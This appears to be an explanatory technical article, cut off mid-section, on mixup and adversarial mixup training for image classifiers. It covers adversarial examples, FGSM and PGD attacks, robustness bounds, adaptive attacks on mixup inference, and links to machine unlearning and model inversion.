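# Adversarial mixup: training on hard interpolated examples, and when it helps

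## What are mixup, adversarial examples and hard mixed examples?

Mixup is a way of training classifiers, the models that assign an input such as a photograph to one of a fixed set of classes. It blends two images into one and blends their labels in the same proportion, whereas ordinary training uses each image with its own label. Plain mixup chooses its blends at random. Adversarial mixup is a family of variants that look for blends on which the model currently does badly and train on those. Most of the research is on images, with some on text. It has aimed to make models more accurate and harder to fool, and more recently to remove the influence of some training data from a trained model.

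### Training between the data points

Ordinary training minimises an average. A loss function ℓ gives a number for each training example, large when the model's output f(x) is far from the correct label y, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to lower the mean over all n examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

*mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the method, starts from a weakness of this average, which is that it depends only on the model's behaviour at the n training examples. Large networks can have far more parameters than there are training examples. The paper mentions one with a million parameters for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Such a network can bring the average close to zero by memorising the examples, and the average does not constrain its output a short distance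 away from them.

The usual remedy is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples, such as mirror images and slight rotations. Someone has to know which alterations leave the class unchanged, and the answer differs between photographs and speech. Each copy also keeps the label of its original, so augmentation of this kind adds nothing in the space between two classes. Mixup fills that space with a rule that needs no knowledge of the data. It takes two training examples at random, (x_i, y_i) and (x_j, y_j), and a mixing ratio λ between 0 and 1, and trains on

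x = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

y = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

Each label is a list of numbers with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, so a mixed label gives the proportion of each class. The rule is based on the assumption that as the input moves in a straight line from one example to another, the output should move in a straight line between their labels. Zhang and colleagues defend this as one of the simplest behaviours a model could have between its data points.

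The ratio λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1)(1 − λ)^(α−1). The distribution is symmetric around one half, and α sets how strongly the method mixes. At α = 1 every ratio is equally likely. At α = 0.2 most draws fall close to 0 or 1, and in about two thirds of the mixtures one image has at least 90 per cent of the weight. As α approaches 0 the method approaches ordinary training, and a large α gives mostly even blends. The code takes only a few lines. It draws λ, shuffles the current batch, and blends the batch with its shuffled copy.

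A small example shows the arithmetic. Take two images of two pixels each, with brightness between 0 and 1. The first is a cat, (0.9, 0.1), with label (1, 0). The second is a dog, (0.1, 0.5), with label (0, 1). With λ = 0.7 the mixed input is

0.7 × (0.9, 0.1) + 0.3 × (0.1, 0.5) = (0.66, 0.22)

and the mixed label is (0.7, 0.3). Suppose the model's output for this input is 80 per cent cat and 20 per cent dog. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, takes the negative logarithm of each predicted probability and weights it by the label:

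−0.7 ln 0.8 − 0.3 ln 0.2 = 0.156 + 0.483 = 0.639

This is 0.7 times the ordinary loss for "cat" plus 0.3 times the ordinary loss for "dog". In *MixUp as Directional Adversarial Training*, Archambault, Mao and colleagues (2019) use the same split to analyse mixup as a scheme that moves an example towards another one and keeps a single label. The best possible output in the example, (0.7, 0.3), has a loss of 0.611, so the loss on a mixture of two classes never reaches zero. An output of 99 per cent cat has a loss of 1.389, which shows how mixup penalises overconfidence between the data points.

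Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020), in *On Mixup Regularization*, write the quantity that mixup minimises as an average over all n² pairs of training examples and over the random ratio:

(1/n²) Σ_i Σ_j E_λ ℓ(f(λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j), λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j)

E_λ stands for the mean over draws of λ. Every term in the expression is an average, and adversarial mixup changes exactly that.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

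The word "adversarial" comes from a separate line of research. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make image classifiers err by adding a change too small for a person to notice, provided that they used the model itself to compute the change. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Formally, if a model classifies an image x correctly, an adversarial example is another valid image within a distance ε of x that the model assigns to a different class. The number ε is called the perturbation budget. Researchers most often measure distance with the ℓ∞ norm, which means that no pixel may change by more than ε. A typical budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.031 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

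In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explain why such small changes can fool a model. A linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total shifts by ε times the number of pixel values times the average size of a weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so an ε of 0.03 shifts the total by about 92 times the average size of a weight. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work.

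Their attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, follows directly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇_x L, gives the effect of each pixel on the loss, and the attack moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises it:

x_adv = x + ε sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The attack uses only the sign of each component of the gradient, not its size. If the gradient at the cat image (0.9, 0.1) is (−2.0, 0.3) and ε is 0.03, the attacked image is (0.87, 0.13).

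One large step works well only if the loss is nearly linear over the whole budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes the image outside the budget, PGD moves it back to the nearest allowed point. PGD often starts from a random point inside the budget.

Adversarial training uses such attacks to make the model more resistant. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a min-max problem:

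min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε

The inner maximization is an attack that searches for the allowed perturbation δ with the highest loss, and the outer minimization trains the model by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, for each batch, the training program runs PGD against the current parameters and then updates them on the perturbed images. It has to repeat the attack every time because a perturbation that raised the loss of an earlier version of the model may not raise the loss of the current one.

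If the true inner maximum is small for an image, no allowed perturbation can fool the model on it. But PGD finds a high point that may not be the highest, which is also a problem in testing. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and a weak attack makes this number too high. The worst case is gradient masking, where a model appears robust because its gradients fail to guide the attack. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrate one cause in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. When a model's probability for the correct class is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing the model's raw scores by a constant restores the gradient without changing the model's decisions,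 and the attack starts to succeed.

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, each with a different loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the input into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the model, up to 5,000 times per image. An input counts as robust if all four fail. They present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. A robustness figure based on FGSM or a short run of PGD is much weaker evidence.

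### From random mixtures to hard ones

Random sampling is a poor way to find a model's mistakes. Szegedy and colleagues distorted handwritten digits with random noise until a person could hardly read them, and their classifier still got about half of them right. It got none right on adversarial versions of the digits, which had far smaller changes. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as "hard example mining" because it picks, out of all the noisy inputs near a training example, the few that the model gets wrong.

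Adversarial mixup applies the same reasoning to mixtures. Plain mixup samples its pairs and ratios without regard to the model, so it may spend much of its effort on mixtures that the model already handles. The adversarial form leaves part of the choice to chance and searches over the rest. With s for whatever the method searches over and S for the range it allows, the general pattern is

min_θ E_(i,j,λ) [ max_(s in S) ℓ(f(x_s), y_s) ]

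where x_s and y_s are the mixed input and label that result from the choice s. If S contains only one option, this is plain mixup again. A mixture with a high loss for the current model is a hard mixed example. Methods differ mainly in what they search over:

- **The ratio.** Liu, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Mixing Policy for Relaxing Locally Linear Constraints in Mixup*, draw λ at random and then shift it slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
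- **The mask that says which pixels come from which image.** The generator network in *Adversarial AutoMixup* (2023) learns to produce masks that make the mixture hard for the classifier.
- **Small perturbations.** FGSM or PGD alters the mixture, or the images that go into it, within a budget ε.
- **The pair itself.** The procedure in *SelecMix* (2022) picks partners so that the mixture contradicts a misleading feature on which the model relies.

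Masks need a formula of their own. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond*, give the basic one, from a method called CutMix:

x = M ⊙ x_i + (1 − M) ⊙ x_j

M is a grid of zeros and ones the same shape as the image, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, so each pixel comes entirely from one image or the other. In CutMix, the mask is a randomly placed rectangle. Learned masks can follow the images' content and may also take values between 0 and 1.

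All of these searches approximate the maximum. Some take one or two gradient steps, while others train a second network to produce hard mixtures, alternating between updating it and the classifier. *SelecMix* fits less closely than the rest because it uses a rule for choosing pairs in place of a direct search over the loss.

A high loss can also come from an uncertain label rather than a fault in the model. In the worked example, the lowest possible loss is 0.611 at λ = 0.7 and 0.693 at λ = 0.5. A search that changes the ratio and the label together can therefore raise the loss just by making the label less certain. The method of Liu and colleagues avoids this by applying the shifted ratio only to the input and keeping the randomly drawn ratio for the label.

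Archambault and colleagues call their scheme "directional adversarial training", but it is not adversarial mixup in the sense above, because it draws both the partner and the ratio at random rather than searching for them.

### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data. The usual motive is privacy law, above all the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The data to remove form the forget set, and the rest of the training data form the retain set. The straightforward method is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set. This retrained model is the reference for judging every other method, but producing one for each request takes too much computation. Because training involves chance, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*,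 define unlearning as successful if it yields the same distribution of models as training without the data would have. Most methods only approximate this goal, and researchers often check the results with a membership inference attack. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, define the attacker's task as deciding whether a given record was in the training data by querying the model. The attack works because models often behave differently on data they trained on.

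After successful unlearning, the attack should do no better than chance at telling forget-set examples from examples the model never saw, which means a score near 50 per cent in a balanced test. Such a score is evidence of forgetting but does not prove it, because *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that attacks of this kind cannot certify that no trace remains. Simple versions are also easy to defeat. *Unlearning Comparator* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attack based on the model's certainty fails if someone flattens the model's output probabilities, even though flattening them removes no knowledge.

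Lee and colleagues call the retrained reference model a gold standard, but *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) disagrees, because the retain set may contain information correlated with the forget set and because another training recipe could give a different, equally valid model. The second objection matters when two unlearning methods differ by a small margin in their distance from a single retrained model.

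Unlearning is deliberate, whereas catastrophic forgetting is the accidental loss of earlier skills when a network learns one task after another. *A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of catastrophic forgetting to McCloskey and Cohen, and classifies it as harmful forgetting and machine unlearning as beneficial forgetting. One of the simplest unlearning methods relies on catastrophic forgetting by continuing to train the model on only the retain set, so that it gradually forgets the rest. Removing the forget set can also destroy knowledge that the model should have kept. *Adversarial Mixup Unlearning* (Peng, Tang and Yang, 2025) calls this catastrophic unlearning and uses hard mixtures of forget-set and retain-set examples to prevent it.

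## Does ordinary mixup make a classifier robust to attack?

Plain mixup is not designed for robustness, since it does not search for worst-case examples. It could still help as a side effect, because an adversarial example exploits a sharp change in the model's output close to an image, and mixup penalises sharp changes between images. In experiments, mixup greatly raises accuracy under FGSM, but PGD at the usual perturbation budget reduces the accuracy of the same kind of model to a few per cent. The mathematics of mixup explains part of this gap.

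### Mixup as a penalty on the model's slope

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?*, rewrite the mixup loss as the ordinary loss plus three terms. They work with losses of the form h(f(x)) − y f(x). The simplest case is two-class logistic loss, where the label y is 0 or 1, the model gives a single score f(x) that is positive when it chooses class 1, and h(s) = ln(1 + e^s). The derivative h′(f(x)) is then the model's probability for class 1, so h′(f(x)) − y is the error in that probability.

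Their derivation begins by getting rid of the mixed label. This loss is linear in the label, so the loss on a mixture splits into a weighted part for each of the two labels, as in the cat and dog example. Over all pairs the two parts mirror each other, and mixup turns out to be equivalent to training on

x_i + (1 − λ)(r − x_i), with the unmixed label y_i

where r is a random training input. The ratio now follows a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution, which favours larger values because each ratio counts in proportion to λ. On average x_i moves this fraction of the way towards r:

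E[1 − λ] = α / (2α + 1)

In this form mixup is a kind of noise that pushes each image towards other images and keeps its label. Zhang, Deng and colleagues treat the push as small and take a second-order Taylor expansion around x_i. The result is their Lemma 3.1, here without the remainder:

L_mix ≈ L_std + R₁ + R₂ + R₃

R₁ = E[1 − λ] · (1/n) Σ_i (h′(f(x_i)) − y_i) ∇f(x_i)·(r̄ − x_i)

R₂ = ½ E[(1 − λ)²] · (1/n) Σ_i h″(f(x_i)) E_r[(∇f(x_i)·(r − x_i))²]

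R₃ = ½ E[(1 − λ)²] · (1/n) Σ_i (h′(f(x_i)) − y_i) E_r[(r − x_i)ᵀ ∇²f(x_i) (r − x_i)]

L_std is the ordinary loss, r̄ is the mean training input, ∇f is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, and ∇²f is the matrix of the score's second derivatives.

R₁ multiplies the model's error on an example by the model's slope in the direction of the mean input. If the data have mean zero and a linear model classifies the example correctly, the product is the absolute error times the absolute score. The term therefore discourages steep slopes where the model's predictions are still uncertain.

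R₂ penalises the square of the slope towards other training inputs. Its weight h″ equals p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability, so the weight is largest when p is 0.5.

R₃ concerns curvature, and its sign depends on the sign of the error, so it can penalise curvature at one example and reward it at another. It is zero for a linear model. ReLU units pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, so the output of a ReLU network is made of linear pieces and R₃ is zero almost everywhere.

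In a toy case, the two training inputs are x = 2 with label 1 and x = −2 with label 0, the model is f(x) = x, and α = 1. The ordinary loss is 0.127. R₁ adds 0.079, R₂ adds 0.070 and R₃ adds nothing, for a total of 0.276. The exact mixup loss is 0.320, so the expansion captures a little over three quarters of the loss that mixing adds.

The formula for R₂ also points to a weakness, because it penalizes slopes only along directions in which the training data vary. If the data have a standard deviation of 0.25 along one direction and 0.01 along another, the penalty due to the data's spread is 625 times smaller for a slope along the narrow direction than for an equal slope along the wide one. An attacker limited in how much they can change each pixel can use the narrow direction just as easily as the wide one.

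### The robustness bound

For a linear model f(x) = θ·x, the worst perturbation of length η points straight along the weight vector θ, against the correct class. To second order, the loss under that attack is

ℓ + η |p − y| ‖θ‖ + ½ η² p(1 − p) ‖θ‖²

where ℓ is the loss without an attack. The attack's effect depends on the error times the slope, and on p(1 − p) times the slope squared. R₁ and R₂ contain the same quantities, so Zhang, Deng and colleagues can compare the two losses term by term.

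Their Theorem 3.1 covers logistic regression. Let d be the number of input dimensions, suppose that every training input has length at least c_x√d, and let R be the smallest absolute cosine between θ and any training input. Then for every θ that classifies all the training inputs correctly, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as the approximate adversarial loss for perturbations of length up to ε√d, with

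ε = R · c_x · E[1 − λ]

A perturbation that changes each pixel by at most ε has length at most ε√d, so the bound also covers ℓ∞ attacks with budget ε. Lowering the mixup loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss within that radius.

The toy case is one-dimensional, so every input lies along the same line and R = 1. With c_x = 2, the radius is 2/3. At that radius, the approximate adversarial loss is 0.230 and the exact one is 0.234, both below the approximate mixup loss of 0.276. R₁ matches the first-order effect of the attack exactly. The gap between the two approximate losses comes from R₂, which includes the spread of the data as well as the slope towards the mean.

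A similar theorem holds for ReLU networks without bias terms. The gradient at each image takes the place of θ, and R becomes the smallest absolute cosine between an image and the gradient at that image.

Several steps in this argument are approximate or conditional. The Taylor expansion treats 1 − λ as small, but mixup often moves an input much of the way towards a completely different image. Zhang, Deng and colleagues find that the expansion closely matches numerical results, but they check only logistic regression and a two-layer network on "two moons", a toy data set of two interlocking crescents in the plane. Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *MixupE*, show that mixup acts on derivatives of every order, and that the expansion may need many terms to leave a small remainder. They add that even if second-order terms explained all of mixup's benefit, it would be hard to train on them directly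 because they depend on each input and are too complicated.

The proof also assumes that the data have mean zero and that every training input is on the correct side of the boundary. The second assumption fails early in training. Zou and colleagues tracked the coefficients in the first-order term while training two residual networks on CIFAR-10, and found that some coefficients were negative early on. Where a coefficient is negative, mixup encourages a steeper slope. To correct this, they added the absolute value of an estimate of the term to the loss, which raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, by 0.8 percentage points over mixup.

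The formula also leaves out part of how a ReLU network behaves. The network's second derivative is zero inside each linear piece, but its slope jumps at the edges between pieces. The formula ignores these jumps, so an attack that crosses many edges can raise the loss by more than the formula predicts. The theorem covers the average loss on the training set, not accuracy on new images. It also does not compare mixup with ordinary training, so a model trained without mixup may have an adversarial loss just as low.

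### How large is the protected radius?

The mixing strength α has only a modest effect on the radius. The average push E[1 − λ] is 0.14 at α = 0.2 and one third at α = 1, and it stays below one half however large α becomes. Even the heaviest mixing therefore makes the radius at most 50% larger than it is at α = 1.

The input size c_x also cannot exceed 0.5 once the data have mean zero, because on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, no pixel can have a standard deviation above 0.5 across the data set.

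That leaves R. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in absolute size. With R = 0.02 as an illustration, c_x at its ceiling and α = 1,

ε = 0.02 × 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.0033, or about 0.85/255

The usual budget of 8/255 is more than nine times as large. To reach it at α = 1, the cosine between every training image and the model's gradient would have to be at least 0.19.

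Zhang, Deng and colleagues measured R in a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, trained on 100 random points in ten dimensions. It rose from 0.00002 to 0.061 during training. Once the network classifies every training point correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its scores. A ReLU network's score is the product of the gradient's length, the input's length and the cosine of the angle between them, so raising the score can raise the cosine. R is a pessimistic summary because it is the minimum cosine, and some points ended above 0.8. But even an R of 0.061 would give a radius of only 2.6/255 in the calculation above, and cosines are usually larger in ten dimensions than in three thousand.

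A minimum over all training inputs also tends to shrink as the data set grows. A version of the result proved for logistic regression avoids this by giving the radius a fixed lower limit, provided that a constant share of the data has at least a certain cosine with every good solution θ. The size of that limit depends on the data.

They conclude that mixup can improve robustness against small attacks, "which tend to be single-step attacks". But the size of an attack's budget is separate from its number of steps. The bound applies to every attack within the protected radius, including PGD, and to none outside it. By these figures, FGSM with a budget of 8/255 is far outside the radius, so the theorem would not explain a mixup model doing well against it.

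### Why FGSM and PGD disagree

In the original test, Zhang, Deng and colleagues trained one network with mixup and one without on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They then attacked both networks with FGSM on 1,000 test images, and the mixup network kept clearly higher accuracy.

Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) report larger tests of the same kind in *Manifold Mixup*. Their method applies mixup inside the network. For each batch, it picks a layer at random, runs two sets of images up to that layer, blends the resulting internal values and the labels in the same ratio, and runs the rest of the network on the blended values. If the chosen layer is the input, this is plain mixup. The table gives the accuracies they report under FGSM, in per cent. They took the figures for PGD adversarial training from Mądry and colleagues.

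| Training method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 36.32 | 21.49 |
| Plain mixup | 71.51 | 56.98 |
| Manifold Mixup | 77.50 | 65.91 |
| PGD adversarial training, 7 steps | 56.10 | 72.80 |

On CIFAR-10, plain mixup appears to beat adversarial training by 15 points, and mixing hidden values appears to beat it by 21. On SVHN, adversarial training stays ahead. Verma and colleagues do not state the attack budget or present these results as full robustness. They expected little protection against an attacker free to move in any direction, because mixing covers only the directions between examples. They found no significant improvement against PGD.

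Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, measured that failure. They trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with plain mixup at α = 1, and it classified 93.8 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell to 3.6 per cent after 10 steps and 3.1 per cent after 200. When the attacker aimed for a particular wrong class, accuracy was at most 1 per cent. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 5.5 per cent after 10 steps. A model that combined mixup with adversarial training still classified 42.5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly after 200 steps.

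The figures of 71.51 and 3.6 per cent come from two papers that used different networks, but architecture is unlikely to explain a gap of 68 points. The more likely cause is that FGSM takes a single step, which finds the worst case only if the gradient keeps the same signs over the whole perturbation budget.

Suppose an attacker can change two pixels by amounts a and b, each between −1 and 1 in units of the budget, and the change in the loss is

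a + 0.1b − 2ab

At the starting point, the gradient is (1, 0.1). Both entries are positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1), where the loss is 0.9 lower than at the start. PGD with steps of 0.1 also begins by raising both pixels, but after one step the gradient for b is negative, so PGD starts lowering that pixel. After twelve steps it reaches (1, −1), where the loss is 2.9 higher. A test with FGSM would rate this model as robust at this input, even though a perturbation within the budget can raise the loss by a large amount.

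FGSM accuracy depends both on how high the loss gets within the budget, which is what robustness means, and on how well the gradient at the unaltered image predicts the loss at the far edge of the budget. A training method can score well by making the gradient a worse predictor. PGD adversarial training lowers the loss that a multi-step search can find, so its FGSM accuracy is closer to its accuracy under a stronger attack. A ranking by FGSM accuracy can therefore put mixup above a far more robust method.

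This is a mild form of gradient masking. Verma and colleagues tested for a severe form by running PGD for 200 steps of 0.01 with no limit on the total change to the image. Accuracy fell to 1 per cent for the plain mixup model and 0 per cent for Manifold Mixup, and they take this as evidence that masking was not the main reason for their FGSM results. An attacker with no limit should always succeed eventually, so a model that survived would have had useless gradients. The test shows that these models' gradients are useful to an attacker over many steps, but a model can pass it and still have gradients that are a poor guide for a single long step. The 1 and 0 per cent figures are also not robust accuracies in the usual sense, because nothing limited the size of the change.

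Papers still use FGSM to compare mixing methods. *S²-FracMix* (2026) measures the robustness of six methods on CIFAR-100 by their error under FGSM, which ranges from 88.35 per cent for the worst to 72.52 per cent for its own method. The spread could reflect real differences in robustness or differences in how well one gradient guides the attack, and FGSM alone cannot distinguish between them.

### Mixing at test time

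A mixup model classifies an attacked image directly, without any mixing. Pang and colleagues thought that this wasted what the model had learned, and proposed to mix at test time as well. Their procedure, mixup inference, blends the incoming image x with a clean image x_s,

λx + (1 − λ)x_s

then classifies the blend, repeats this with other clean images and averages the outputs. In their experiments they averaged over 30 runs. The ratio λ is fixed. The clean images can come from the class that the model predicts for x or, in the version that defended better, from all the other classes.

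They give two reasons why this should weaken an attack. Blending scales a perturbation δ in x down to λδ, so at λ = 0.6 a perturbation of 8/255 shrinks to 4.8/255. Blending also moves the image to a distant, random point, where a perturbation that changes the prediction near the original image may have little effect. The model should still recognise the original because mixup trained it to predict each image's label in proportion to that image's share of the blend.

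Pang and colleagues tested this mostly with attackers who did not know about the defence, and who therefore ran PGD on the bare model and submitted the result. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 8/255. "Mixup with adversarial training" is the combined method mentioned above.

| Model and test-time defence | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
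| Mixup, no defence | 93.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Mixup, random rotation | 82.0 | 21.8 | 18.2 |
| Mixup, mixup inference | 83.9 | 26.1 | 18.3 |
| Mixup with adversarial training, no defence | 89.7 | 46.7 | 42.5 |
| Mixup with adversarial training, random rotation | 83.4 | 57.8 | 55.9 |
| Mixup with adversarial training, mixup inference | 84.2 | 64.5 | 63.3 |

Mixup inference appears to raise accuracy after 200 attack steps by 15 to 21 points and to lower accuracy on clean images by 5 to 10 points. For the plain mixup model, rotating the image at random works equally well after 200 steps, which suggests that much of the benefit for that model comes from disturbing a perturbation made for another input. Pang and colleagues argue against this reading with a control in which they applied mixup inference to a model trained without mixup. Its accuracy was only 6.1 per cent after 200 steps.

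An adaptive attack is one designed to take the defence into account. Pang and colleagues tried one and found that the defence still helped. Tramèr and colleagues examined this evaluation in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) and noticed that, on the adversarially trained model, the adaptive attack did little better than the attack that ignored the defence. Accuracy was roughly 57 per cent under the adaptive attack and 63.4 per cent under the other. This was a warning sign, because an attacker who knows the defence should usually do much better.

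Tramèr and colleagues found the cause in the source code, which ran PGD several times to make separate adversarial examples and then averaged the finished perturbations. If each run fails because the defence is random, the average is likely to fail too. Their own attack averaged at every step instead. It mixed the image with as many clean images as the defence used, computed the gradient through the whole procedure, took one small step and drew new clean images for the next. Fifty steps of 1/255 reduced accuracy to 43.9 per cent. The same model without mixup inference scored 42.5 per cent.

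An apparent gain of 21 points had shrunk to 1.4. Tramèr and colleagues expected that more steps or repeated attempts would lower the figure further, but did not run them because each step takes a lot of computation. They attacked only the strongest version, which used adversarial training. Plain mixup with mixup inference scored only 18.3 per cent even against an attacker who ignored the defence, so its score has less room to fall. Mixup inference also reduces accuracy on clean images, while giving almost no protection against an informed attacker.

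### AutoAttack and memorisation results from 2026

For several years, most robustness figures for plain mixup came from FGSM or PGD. *Confidently Wrong* (Zhang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) now adds results from AutoAttack, although it studies a different problem, model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct private training images, such as faces, from a trained model. The attacker adjusts an image generator's settings until the model assigns the generated face to the target person with high confidence.

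In one study, plain mixup with α = 2.5 made inversion attacks much harder. On FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 people, one such attack succeeded in 85.93 per cent of cases against an ordinary ResNet-152 and in 10.93 per cent against the mixup model. The model's accuracy on clean test images fell by 1.75 points. Mixup protected better than every other defence in seven of the eight settings tested.

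Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, had already linked such protection to a loss of robustness. They argue that defences against inversion work by making a model rely more on features that small perturbations can change. They measured robustness with AutoAttack on 1,024 validation images at a range of ℓ∞ budgets. Zhang, Lan and colleagues followed this approach with budgets of 0.00001, 0.0005 and 0.0025, all far below the usual 0.031. Mixup models had lower robust accuracy than regular ones in all twelve comparisons. The table gives the results for the two larger budgets, in per cent.

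| Data and network | Regular, 0.0005 | Mixup, 0.0005 | Regular, 0.0025 | Mixup, 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, ResNet-152 | 84.7 | 75.6 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| FaceScrub, DenseNet-121 | 94.5 | 85.8 | 26.0 | 0.0 |
| CelebA, ResNet-152 | 70.7 | 58.9 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| CelebA, DenseNet-121 | 84.3 | 73.7 | 18.7 | 0.0 |

Lower accuracy on clean images does not explain the difference. With DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub, the mixup model was slightly more accurate than the regular one on the clean test set (97.75 against 97.11 per cent), but under attack it was 0.7 points less accurate at the smallest budget and 8.7 points less accurate at a budget of 0.0005.

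Mixup merely failed to help against PGD, but here it did harm, even at very small budgets. This does not contradict the theorem. The images measure 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, giving 150,528 dimensions, in which two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.0026. With α = 2.5 and c_x at its maximum, the same rough calculation as before gives a radius of about 0.0005, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing at the two larger budgets. Even inside the radius, it limits a mixup model's adversarial loss but does not show that this loss is lower than an ordinary model's.

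This result comes from only four networks, all of which recognise faces and started from weights trained on ImageNet. Zhang, Lan and colleagues chose α on one of them, to defend against inversion. Milder mixing on ordinary photographs might do less harm. They consider the loss of robust accuracy small for the protection gained. At a budget of 0.0005, mixup lowered robust accuracy by 0.12 to 0.28 points for each point by which it lowered the inversion attack's success. For a defence from Torp and colleagues, the loss was 1.30 to 1.78 points in the three settings where the comparison was possible, and robust accuracy at that budget was zero.

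Another study tests the original motive for mixup, which was to stop networks from memorising their training examples. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) give every training image an extra, fixed random label and train one added layer to predict it from the network's internal features. The random labels are unrelated to what the images show, so the added layer can succeed only if the features identify individual images. Training this layer does not alter the rest of the network.

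To test mixup, Becker and colleagues blended the images, class labels and random labels during training, then measured memorisation on unmixed images. They used a WideResNet-16-4, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-100. Stronger mixing made the random labels harder to predict, but memorisation was still substantial at α = 10, where most blends are close to even. A network can therefore fit the blends and still keep a good deal of information about single images.

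Removing the rest of this memorisation probably would not make a model robust. Becker and colleagues also built a penalty that suppresses it directly, and tested it on a vision transformer, another type of image network, trained on ImageNet. With a budget of 1/255, accuracy rose from 16.6 to 18.0 per cent under PGD and from 17.6 to 18.5 per cent under one of the AutoAttack components.

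## What happens when adversarial perturbation is combined with mixing?

Plain mixup fails under PGD because it trains on random points between images rather than the worst-case points near them. Adversarial training covers those nearby points, but it lowers accuracy on clean images, and its robustness only partly generalizes to new images. Several groups have combined the two methods, with designs that differ in what they mix and whether they attack before, during or after mixing. Most combinations gain at least two points of accuracy over a matched baseline under PGD, but usually only about one under AutoAttack.

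In the formulas below, x_m = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j is the mixture and y_m is the label mixed in the same proportion. The ε-box is the set of perturbations whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. The budget ε is 8/255 unless stated otherwise. PGD-20 means PGD with 20 steps.

### Mixing first, then attacking

The simplest combination treats the mixture as an ordinary training image. For each pair of images, the training program:

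1. draws λ and forms x_m and y_m
2. runs PGD on x_m to look for the perturbation δ in the ε-box with the highest loss against y_m
3. updates the model on x_m + δ

The loss is

max_δ ℓ(f(x_m + δ), y_m)

In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) combined adversarial training with mixing to try to reduce overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 with a range of mixing strengths. The best strength, α = 1.4, gave 50.9 per cent accuracy under PGD attack at the end of training. Adversarial training without mixing gave 53.1 per cent with early stopping.

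Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) used the same design as a baseline for their own method in *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification*. Compared with adversarial training alone, the baseline raised accuracy under PGD-100 from 49.8 to 51.9 per cent but lowered accuracy on clean images from 83.3 to 78.5 per cent. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, was nearly unchanged, going from 47.3 to 47.1 per cent.

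### Attacking first, then mixing

Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, reverse the order. Their aim is to win back the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. For each batch, the program:

1. mixes the clean images as in plain mixup and computes the loss L_c
2. runs PGD on each image separately, against its own label
3. mixes the attacked images and their labels and computes the loss L_a
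4. updates the model on the average, (L_c + L_a)/2

The adversarial half of the loss is

L_a = ℓ(f(λ(x_i + δ_i) + (1 − λ)(x_j + δ_j)), y_m)

where δ_i is the perturbation that PGD found for x_i alone. The attack ignores the mixture, so the result need not be a hard mixed example.

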